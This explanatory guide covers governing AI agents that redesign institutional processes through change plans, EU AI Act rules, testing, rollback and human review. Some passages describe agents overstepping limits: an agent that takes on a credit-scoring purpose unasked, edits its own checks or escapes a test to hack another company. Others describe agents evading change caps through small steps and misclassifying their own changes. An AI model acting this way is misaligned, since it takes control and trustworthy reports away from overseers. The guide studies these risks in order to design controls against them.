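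Manufacturers have been slow to adopt these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Most of those devices predate the final guidance, so the share may have risen since. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted whether the heavy preparation would speed up changes. At least one manufacturer has used a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update to Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung disease, had to meet the same statistical targets as the original and perform no worse in subgroups of patients. This shows that the method is workable, but not that it prevents more harm than reviewing each change would.

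### What a bank or university can copy

Most of the plan's content also applies to the bank's scam warning. The description could let the agent change the amount that triggers the warning, within a range of £300 to £500, at most once a month. The protocol would list the tests for each change and the results that would stop it. The impact assessment would cover whether customers who see more warnings begin to ignore them, and what happens if the bank adds other warnings at the same time.

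Pass marks for an AI's changes are harder to set outside medicine. A device manufacturer can often compare its software's results with an agreed diagnosis, but two experienced lecturers may disagree about an essay, and a bank often cannot check whether it was right to block a payment. Plans in banks and universities should therefore mainly cover changes whose results staff can observe, such as waiting times or the number of warnings customers see.

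The FDA earns nothing from the product, reviews the plan before any change takes effect and can authorise a device without authorising its plan. It also recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and their tests. A bank or university that approves its own plan has none of these safeguards unless it arranges a substitute. It could give the power to refuse the plan to the bank's risk department or a committee of academics from other faculties. These reviewers still work for the institution, so it should give its AI less freedom to make changes than a regulator might. A hospital also needs its own plan, because the manufacturer's plan covers the device but not the hospital's procedures around it.

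### When a change makes a system legally new

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in less detail. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed it for. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance.

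Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer continues to use the system. However, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be.

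*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, describes a borderline case in which a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. They have not changed the code or the training data, but the system may now carry different risks. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The same question would arise if an agent adjusted the cut-off in a bank's credit-scoring system. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on such points, and CERRE reported in June that they were still in preparation.

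A deployer can also become a provider, with a provider's duties, under Article 25 if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE's example is a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the underlying model, because it has put the model to a high-risk use. It must then carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

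### An agent that gives itself a new purpose

Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose agent to summarise letters about loans, and a manager tells it to clear a backlog of applications. The agent builds a process that ranks applicants by how likely they seem to repay and sends the lowest third to a slower queue. The bank is now using AI to assess creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act, without anyone there having decided to do so.

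CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such a case, since it depends on someone changing the system's purpose and here the new purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour. The bank set the goal, gave the agent access to the applications and used the rankings, though it could argue that it had modified nothing. If a court accepted that argument, institutions would gain a legal advantage from knowing as little as possible about their agents. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a bank that discovers such a process should stop it and assume that restarting it would make the bank the provider.

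Under the scoring scale, a process with a new purpose gets 3 for novelty and needs approval, so the owner can compare it with Annex III before launch. The owner should also check whether the vendor's terms forbid high-risk use, because the bank might then have to complete a conformity assessment without the vendor's help. Staff can cause the same drift with no agent involved. In another of CERRE's examples, personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and some begin using it to compare candidates. The institution therefore needs to check what people use its AI tools for as well as what the tools build.

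### Choosing between approval, a plan and notice

Only individual approval ensures that a person sees the actual change before it affects anyone, so it is the right rule for serious or unfamiliar changes. Its weakness is that reviewers with many changes to approve are more likely to show automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it properly.

With a plan, people decide which changes to allow before anyone is waiting for an answer, and the tests are equally strict whenever a change is made. But people can list only the changes they foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on an EU proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices, argues that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes when they apply. The objection is probably stronger for an agent that designs processes, because an institution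 uses it partly to get ideas its staff have not had. A plan is therefore better suited to adjusting an existing process than to inventing a new one.

Giving notice only after a change takes little effort and delays nothing, but the change has already affected people by the time anyone reads about it. This approach is safe only where the harm is slight and the institution can undo it completely. There is a case for using it more widely in emergencies, when an attack would continue while a defensive rule waited for approval. The institution could let such a rule take effect at once but expire after 24 hours unless the owner approves it. Anyone the rule treats wrongly on the first day would still be harmed, so the plan should list the kinds of emergency rule it allows.

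### Stopping plans and tiers from being stretched

A plan that permits "changes that improve fraud detection" permits almost any change. Whoever drafts the plan has a reason to write it broadly, because each extra item it covers avoids a later request for approval. The AI Act creates a similar incentive. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the initial conformity assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later. An institution can discourage broad drafting by requiring a strict format for the plan.

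*Each entry in a plan names one setting or step, the range within which the AI may change it, the test the change must pass and the date on which the permission expires.*

Before the plan is approved, a colleague from outside the team should try to write the most harmful change it would allow. If that change is alarming, the plan allows too much.

Even a narrow plan can allow a large change through a series of small ones. For example, an insurer's plan might let its agent make cuts of up to 5% at a time to the amount below which it approves claims automatically. After ten weekly cuts of 5%, a threshold of £1,000 would fall to £599, though every cut followed the plan. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the record would look the same whether the agent was improving the process in small steps or evading a limit on changes. A cumulative cap, measured from the last version a person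 approved, would prevent such a build-up. With a 10% cap, the agent could make two cuts, to £902.50, but would need the owner's approval for a third.

A cap on one setting will not catch an agent that makes small changes to several. The insurer can also run a fixed set of past cases through the current process and the last approved one, and calculate

*D* = cases decided differently ÷ cases in the set.

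If the set contains 10,000 cases and the cap on *D* is 1%, the agent must ask when more than 100 cases come out differently. If each weekly change affects another 30 cases, the agent would have to ask in the fourth week. The insurer should apply the cap to each group of patients separately. The 60 people who need the rare-disease infusion make up only 0.6% of the set, so the process could start refusing all of them without exceeding a cap on the whole set.

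CERRE suggests that EU regulators consider periodically checking whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, while weighing the extra work for companies. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its content. The concern about workload is fair, but software can check changes against a cumulative cap after each update with little extra work.

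*The AI needs approval once its changes since a person last approved the process add up to more than a set limit, for any one setting or any group of people.*

Small changes to one system can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update to the first system may comply with its own plan and still make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second system. A plan should therefore list every process that uses the changed output, and its tests should cover those processes.

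The tiers fail if the AI decides each change's tier, because an agent that misjudges a change will probably misjudge its tier too. Suppose a university's agent starts sending each essay to the marker with the fewest left to read, and rates this as an administrative change with 7 points. A lecturer in the department might know that the fastest marker is also the harshest, so the change could lower some students' degree results. She would give it 3 for severity, and the change would go to the owner.

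Even in regulated fields, the party making a change often classifies it. The FDA lets manufacturers make the first judgement about whether a change fits their authorised plan. This is tolerable because the plan is specific, the manufacturer must document its reasoning and the penalties are serious. An AI agent faces no penalties, so an institution needs a firmer separation between the agent making a change and whoever classifies it.

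*A person, or fixed software rules that a person has approved, assigns each change to a tier. The AI that proposed the change may ask for a stricter tier but never a looser one.*

The software can sort most changes by the settings they touch and send anything it does not recognise to a person. Each month, someone outside the project should score a random sample of the changes that needed only a notice, without seeing the original scores. A second AI system could help, but it may have the same blind spots as the first if both use the same underlying model. These checks do not work if the agent can edit the tier rules, the plan, the tests, its own permissions or the audit record. The institution should block such edits in its systems, since an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction not to make them.

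## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a new process

An owner can approve a fraud rule for good reasons and still find that it blocks legitimate payments. The institution therefore needs evidence that a rule works before applying it to every customer, and a way to withdraw it afterwards. A change that needs only a notice can go straight into monitored use, but one that needs the owner's approval should pass through six stages.

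| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The owner writes down what the change is for, whom it affects and what counts as a failure | Two colleagues who read the document separately agree on which sample cases would be failures |
| Independent test | People who did not design the change try it on past cases and on difficult invented ones | The change meets pass marks fixed beforehand, overall and for each group at risk |
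| Shadow run | The new process runs beside the old one without taking effect | Enough clean cases to support the failure rate the owner claims, and an explanation of where the two processes disagree |
| Staged release | The new process handles a small random share of cases | Results stay within the limits, and staff have practised a rollback |
| Full use | The new process handles every case | Results stay within the limits for as long as it runs |
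| Scheduled re-approval | The owner decides afresh, by a fixed date, whether to keep the process | Recent results, and a list of what has changed around the process |

The designer of a new process should not also test it, because a designer's mistakes tend to reappear in the designer's own tests. If an agent builds an approval route that can read only one diagnosis per patient, its test patients will probably have one diagnosis each. For the same reason, a second copy of the agent's model is not an independent tester. Testers also need an environment cut off from live systems. CNA reported that in July 2026 an AI agent escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

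A shadow run can fill the gap that blocked payments leave in a bank's fraud records. Payments that the new process would block still go through, so the bank can see whether customers dispute them. But the run cannot show how people will respond to the new process, because nobody has experienced it yet. The bank will see customers giving up after a refusal, or fraudsters changing their methods, only in the staged release.

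Choosing at random which cases go through the new process first gives the institution a comparison group, which CommBank's figures for two different half-years did not have. A rule that would wrongly stop 200 payments a day in full use would wrongly stop about two a day if released to 1% of payments. However, staff would take longer to notice two errors a day than 200, so a small release has to last longer.

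Re-approval is necessary even if nobody modifies the process, because its customers and the systems around it will change. If the owner has not signed the re-approval by the due date, the fallback should take over. Otherwise a busy owner could renew the process by doing nothing.

Zafin, a supplier of banking software, uses some of these checks for software changes that AI agents write. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how people approve the request, the plan and the result. An agent that meets an ambiguous instruction must ask a person and wait for the answer. After deployment, Zafin reruns fixed test tasks on a schedule to detect drift. The company reports that its system cut effort by 38% on one product and 76% on another, across a total of 49 changes. These figures rest on staff estimates of how long the work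 would otherwise have taken, and all six authors work for Zafin. The figures suggest that a firm can work with such checks, but they don't measure how many faulty changes the checks catch.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a process fails in a share *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

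(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An owner therefore needs 3,000 clean cases to claim, with 95% confidence, that the process fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. With 300 clean cases, the owner can claim only that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100. If the test has one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the 1-in-1,000 claim requires roughly 4,700 cases.

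Surgeons use this rule too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 to doctors who read reports of operations with no complications. Zero complications in 50 operations is compatible with a true complication rate of about 6%.

The rule depends on assumptions that institutions can easily break. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists three: the cases are independent, each has only two possible outcomes, and the probability of failure stays constant. CommBank's payments would supply 3,000 cases in about 13 seconds, but a 13-second test on a Tuesday afternoon is weak evidence of how the process would perform on a Saturday night. A university might test a marking workflow on 3,000 essays from 40 courses. If the workflow marks either all the essays in a course well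 or all of them badly, the university has in effect tested only 40 cases, so the bound is about 7%.

The arithmetic also assumes that checkers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

An agent can also draft many versions of a rule quickly, which makes it more likely that one will pass testing by luck. Suppose it drafts 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cases. Any one version has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 fresh cases without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 64%. The owner should therefore ask how many versions the agent tried, and test the chosen one again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

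Even a correct claim about the average failure rate can hide a serious failure in a small group. Patients who need the rare-disease infusion made up 0.6% of the insurer's cases in the earlier example, so a random test of 3,000 cases would include about 18 of them. If the new process wrongly refuses one in ten of these patients and makes no other mistakes, the test has a 15% chance of finding nothing wrong. The overall failure rate would be 0.06%, so the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 would be true but would not protect these patients.

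To support the same claim for this group alone, the insurer would need 3,000 such patients, which would take about 500,000 randomly chosen cases. It can reach 3,000 with fewer cases by deliberately including more of these patients in the test. If it has only 60 such patients, a person should check how the new process would handle each one's case.

Small institutions will often have to claim less. If a shadow run on a course's 400 essays finds no errors, it supports an upper bound of about 1 in 133 on the error rate. The owner should record that figure and decide whether it is acceptable, but should not compare it with the old process's measured error rate. Suppose the old process failed twice in 10,000 cases and the new one has not failed in 300. The new bound of 1% is fifty times the old rate, but only because 300 cases are so few. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly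 notes that the rule is pessimistic and can mislead people who use it to compare options.

### Knight Capital in 2012

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, changed an automated process and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fault lay in conventional software, but the launch of an AI-designed process could go wrong in the same ways. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

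The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote and installed new code for it in SMARS, a system that split customers' orders and sent the parts to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the function's code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

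Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Staff had little chance to discover the mistake during the installation because the exchange's programme had not yet opened.

When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

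The SEC identified several missing controls:

- Knight had no written rule that a second technician must check an installation.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen showed no limits and raised no alarm.
- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

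From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It probably could have, but it would have caught only installation mistakes. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have limited the loss from almost any fault in the router, including faults no tester had foreseen.

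### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Knight's loss came from a combination of changes. Leaving Power Peg unused for years did no harm by itself, and neither did moving the counter while Power Peg stayed off. Reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had removed the old code. Testing each change separately could have missed the danger.

The same thing can happen in an office process. Suppose an insurer's agent shortens the time patients have to send missing documents from 14 days to seven. Under a separate change, the insurer sends letters to patients without online accounts instead of calling them. Either change alone would leave these patients enough time to reply. With both, a patient whose letter takes five days to arrive has only two days left, and the patients without online accounts may be mostly old.

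De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also simulated their lending example, in which cautious agents mark down applicants with short credit histories. The simulation had 200 agents and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. Over 400 steps, the agents became more cautious about uncertain estimates. No agent failed its own check, yet the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the researchers added a monitor that cut some agents' authority and corrected the others whenever the gap passed 5 points, the gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

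This evidence comes from a formal argument and a simulation, not from observing a bank. The formal argument is a counterexample, which proves that agents can pass every local check and still discriminate together, but not that they often do. The simulation adds less than it appears to, because the researchers programmed the agents' caution to rise, and the widening gap follows largely from that set-up. The agents were also simple formulas, and the monitor could see the true gap without delay. The researchers warn that the size of the effect will not carry over to real lending. Knight is an observed case of changes failing together, but it involved a malfunction, not discrimination.

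*Before each launch, the institution tests the whole process as it will stand after the change, and compares outcomes for each affected group from the first step to the last.*

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten changes that staff can switch on or off separately produce 1,024 versions of the process. It is more practical to launch one change at a time in each process and test three versions: the current one, the new one and the one that would remain after a rollback. This slows down an agent that produces many good ideas, but it lets staff tell which change caused a problem.

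### When to stop, and who may do it

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. A stop rule should reverse that order.

*Each process has written limits on measured results. When a result passes its limit, the process stops, and staff look for the cause afterwards.*

A lower limit for withdrawing a process catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The owner of the fraud rule expected it to stop 40 genuine payments a day and promised to withdraw it above 60. If the errors occur independently, chance alone would push the count above 60 less than once in two years. If the true average doubled to 80, the count would almost certainly pass 60 on the first day. A limit of 45 would detect smaller increases, but it would also call for withdrawing a rule that was working as expected about one day in five, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

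Where harm is serious, the limit should apply to an earlier warning sign. An insurer that counts missed infusions will stop its new renewal process only after patients have missed them. It could instead count renewals still unfinished ten days before the infusion is due. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested a related approach, a monitor that compares the overall mix of an AI system's decisions with the expected mix. In their simulation, its median warning came 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. Because they built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first, the result does not show that real failures give such early signs.

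Software has to apply the limit to processes as fast as Knight's, because no person can react quickly enough. People can apply it to slower processes, provided they do not need permission.

*Anyone on duty who works with the process may pause it. Only the accountable owner may restart it, and the AI agent can neither restart it nor change its limits.*

The rule deliberately favours pausing. An unnecessary pause usually slows work for a few hours, but if a clerk has to find a director first, the errors may continue for just as long. Managers may worry that nervous staff will pause too often. The owner can review each pause but should not punish one made in good faith, or other clerks will delay pausing when they should. Fraudsters who learn the limits may trigger them on purpose, so a bank should keep the figures confidential and make sure its fallback can withstand an attack.

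A problem that develops slowly can be handled with measures short of a full stop. The same paper proposes a series of steps, from closer monitoring through reduced authority and isolation to shutdown. According to CNA, the Financial Stability Board's final guidance asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such a trigger could serve as an early step. An agent that exceeds a limit set below the shutdown threshold might still draft changes but no longer install them.

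The fallback also needs testing. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, but orders were still arriving with the new flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. An old process may also depend on a data field that the institution has since deleted, or on staff who have moved to other jobs. A practice rollback during the staged release would reveal such problems while they affect few cases.

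### Cases in the queue and cases already decided

Stopping a process leaves some cases half finished. The institution should decide beforehand what will happen to them, since staff will have little time to think about it during an incident.

*Cases that the process has not started go to the fallback. A person decides cases that are under way, and each keeps its original place in the queue. The institution holds back decisions that have not yet taken effect.*

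Holding everything back can also cause harm. If a patient's approval runs out while her renewal is in the queue, the insurer should extend the approval until someone decides on the renewal. A bank might instead hold a large payment to a new account, because a day's delay is usually easier to repair than a theft. The plan should specify a temporary outcome for each kind of case.

Rollback also has to deal with the cases that the faulty process has already decided.

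*The institution finds and decides again every case that the withdrawn process may have handled wrongly, without waiting for the people affected to complain.*

Complaints would reveal only some of these cases. The institution needs to know which version handled each case so that it can rerun the affected cases through the fallback and send any with different results to a person. If reviewing all of them would cost too much, the institution can start with the most serious outcomes and check a random sample of the rest, then review in full any group where the sample finds errors.

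The institution should generally not reverse errors that helped people. Someone who received a payment in good faith may have spent it, and Robodebt showed how much damage an institution can do when it reclaims money on doubtful grounds. The exceptions are when the law requires recovery, the person acted dishonestly, or the mistake endangers someone, as when an unsafe treatment has been approved.

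### Harm that rollback cannot undo

A bank can release a wrongly stopped payment and refund the charges, and a university can correct a mark. These repairs undo the harm only if the error has had no further consequences. If a student lost a job offer because her degree result was wrong, a corrected certificate does not bring the offer back. Approving an infusion later does not undo a hospital stay caused by missing it.

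In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's trades gave some traders outside the firm worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave others better ones. Switching off SMARS could not change the prices of trades already made.

A stop rule limits how often irreversible harm happens, but it cannot protect the first person harmed. For processes that can cause such harm, an institution should require stronger evidence before release and add a delay between each decision and its effect. An insurer could hold every refusal from a new approval route for two days while a nurse reads the file, and continue the patient's existing treatment until she has finished. This costs money and slows the process down, but it is justified while the evidence is thin. If harm has already occurred, the institution owes the person compensation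 and practical help, such as a letter to an employer who withdrew a job offer.

### Incident reports

*After every stop, the owner writes a report that gives the time of the first error, the first warning and the stop; the number of people affected; the harm that remains; the cause; and the other processes that could fail in the same way.*

The time between the first warning and stopping the process shows how well the monitoring worked. At Knight, the first e-mail arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened. The institution should also write reports on near misses, where staff caught a fault before it affected anyone, because these provide the same information with much less harm.

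The last item in the report is the easiest to neglect. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added a line to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Ten months later another of them, SMARS, sent erroneous orders.

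## Making human review catch errors

A stop rule works only on errors that show up in a measurement, and many don't. For example, a wrongly refused treatment looks like any other refusal until someone reads the patient's file. Institutions therefore have a person review the AI's decisions before they take effect, and legislators rely on this reviewer for much of the public's protection. Experiments suggest that reviewers often accept the AI's mistakes, although how an institution arranges the work affects how often this happens.

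### What the law requires of a reviewer

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between provider and deployer. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

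Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to show that reviewers find errors. The Harvard JOLT Digest criticises laws of this kind for requiring oversight without also requiring the capacity to carry it out. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

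Most of these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, but data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution might try to avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer.

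The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

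The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have to give her one and the bank generally would not have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the ruling depends on a finding about how banks used the scores. A score that lenders weigh alongside much other evidence might not count as a decision. The Court did not examine how carefully any bank employee had read an application, and the case involved two separate companies. Even so, an insurer whose nurses confirm nearly everything its approval route recommends should expect a patient to argue that the recommendation was the decision.

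In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained "meaningful human involvement" in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to alter the decision before it affects anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because this applies to every decision.

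Designing the system does not count as involvement either. By the same reasoning, an owner who approved an AI-written rule in March has not taken part in a refusal it produces in June. The draft exempts simple rules that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a complicated rule that an agent wrote and a person only approved, so an institution would be unwise to rely on it for such rules.

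In practice, human review can be meaningful for the people a process accepts but not for those it rejects. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO examined employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought their managers made the decisions. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate's score. He reads the "green" candidates' answers but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button.

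In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers' accounts, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. According to *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, so the fine does not settle how much review is enough. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to suffice.

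A UK institution that cannot review every case properly can lawfully accept that its decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. These include information, a chance to object and a person who will look at the case on request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this review on request "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement before the decision. It protects only people who ask, but it is better than having a reviewer who doesn't read the cases. The rules may still change, since the ICO's statutory code on AI is not due before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO already expects approval thresholds proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data.

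### Green's objection and a reply from Pennsylvania

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the checks these policies assign to them. He concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check makes a risky system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

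The best evidence that human reviewers can catch errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

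These were experienced staff doing real work, and nobody had warned them about the fault. Without them, the county would probably have acted on more of the wrong scores. Green's first step is therefore too strong as a general claim. But an institution cannot assume that its own reviewers resemble Allegheny's, so his demand for evidence before launch still stands. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has an override button, but it would not provide the evidence Green demands.

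### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 suggestions incorrect.

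| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The study was small, and radiologists might take more care with real patients than with test images, though in a clinic they would also have a queue of cases to get through.

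Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

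Explanations of a model's output may also fail to help reviewers catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop. A provider could supply such images to meet Article 14's requirement that reviewers can interpret the output, and the reviewers might still follow a biased system.

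In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring choices with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants gave priority to their employer's interests over fairness. It is also hard for a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time to notice a pattern of discrimination.

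Human reviewers sometimes correct many errors. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten, which amounts to more than 500 corrected readings. These figures do not count the tool's errors that the radiologists accepted.

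All these studies concern people who review individual cases. There is much less evidence on people who review process changes, such as an AI-written fraud rule. Their task is probably harder because they must imagine the cases the rule will apply to.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer can overrule the AI only if she can tell what the right answer is, and she may get worse at that. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

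The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. It was observational, so something else that changed at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. This is enough evidence to justify watching for lost skill, but not enough to predict how much skill a loan officer would lose.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that oversight rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. The cases that staff handle without AI to keep the fallback working can also help show whether they have this ability. If a reviewer's unaided accuracy falls over several months, her agreement with the AI becomes weaker evidence that the AI is right.

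### How many hours review takes

An insurer whose process produces 400 approvals a day, each needing six minutes of review, has 2,400 minutes of work, or 40 hours. The number of reviewers it needs is

reviewers = cases a day × minutes per case ÷ (60 × review hours per person a day).

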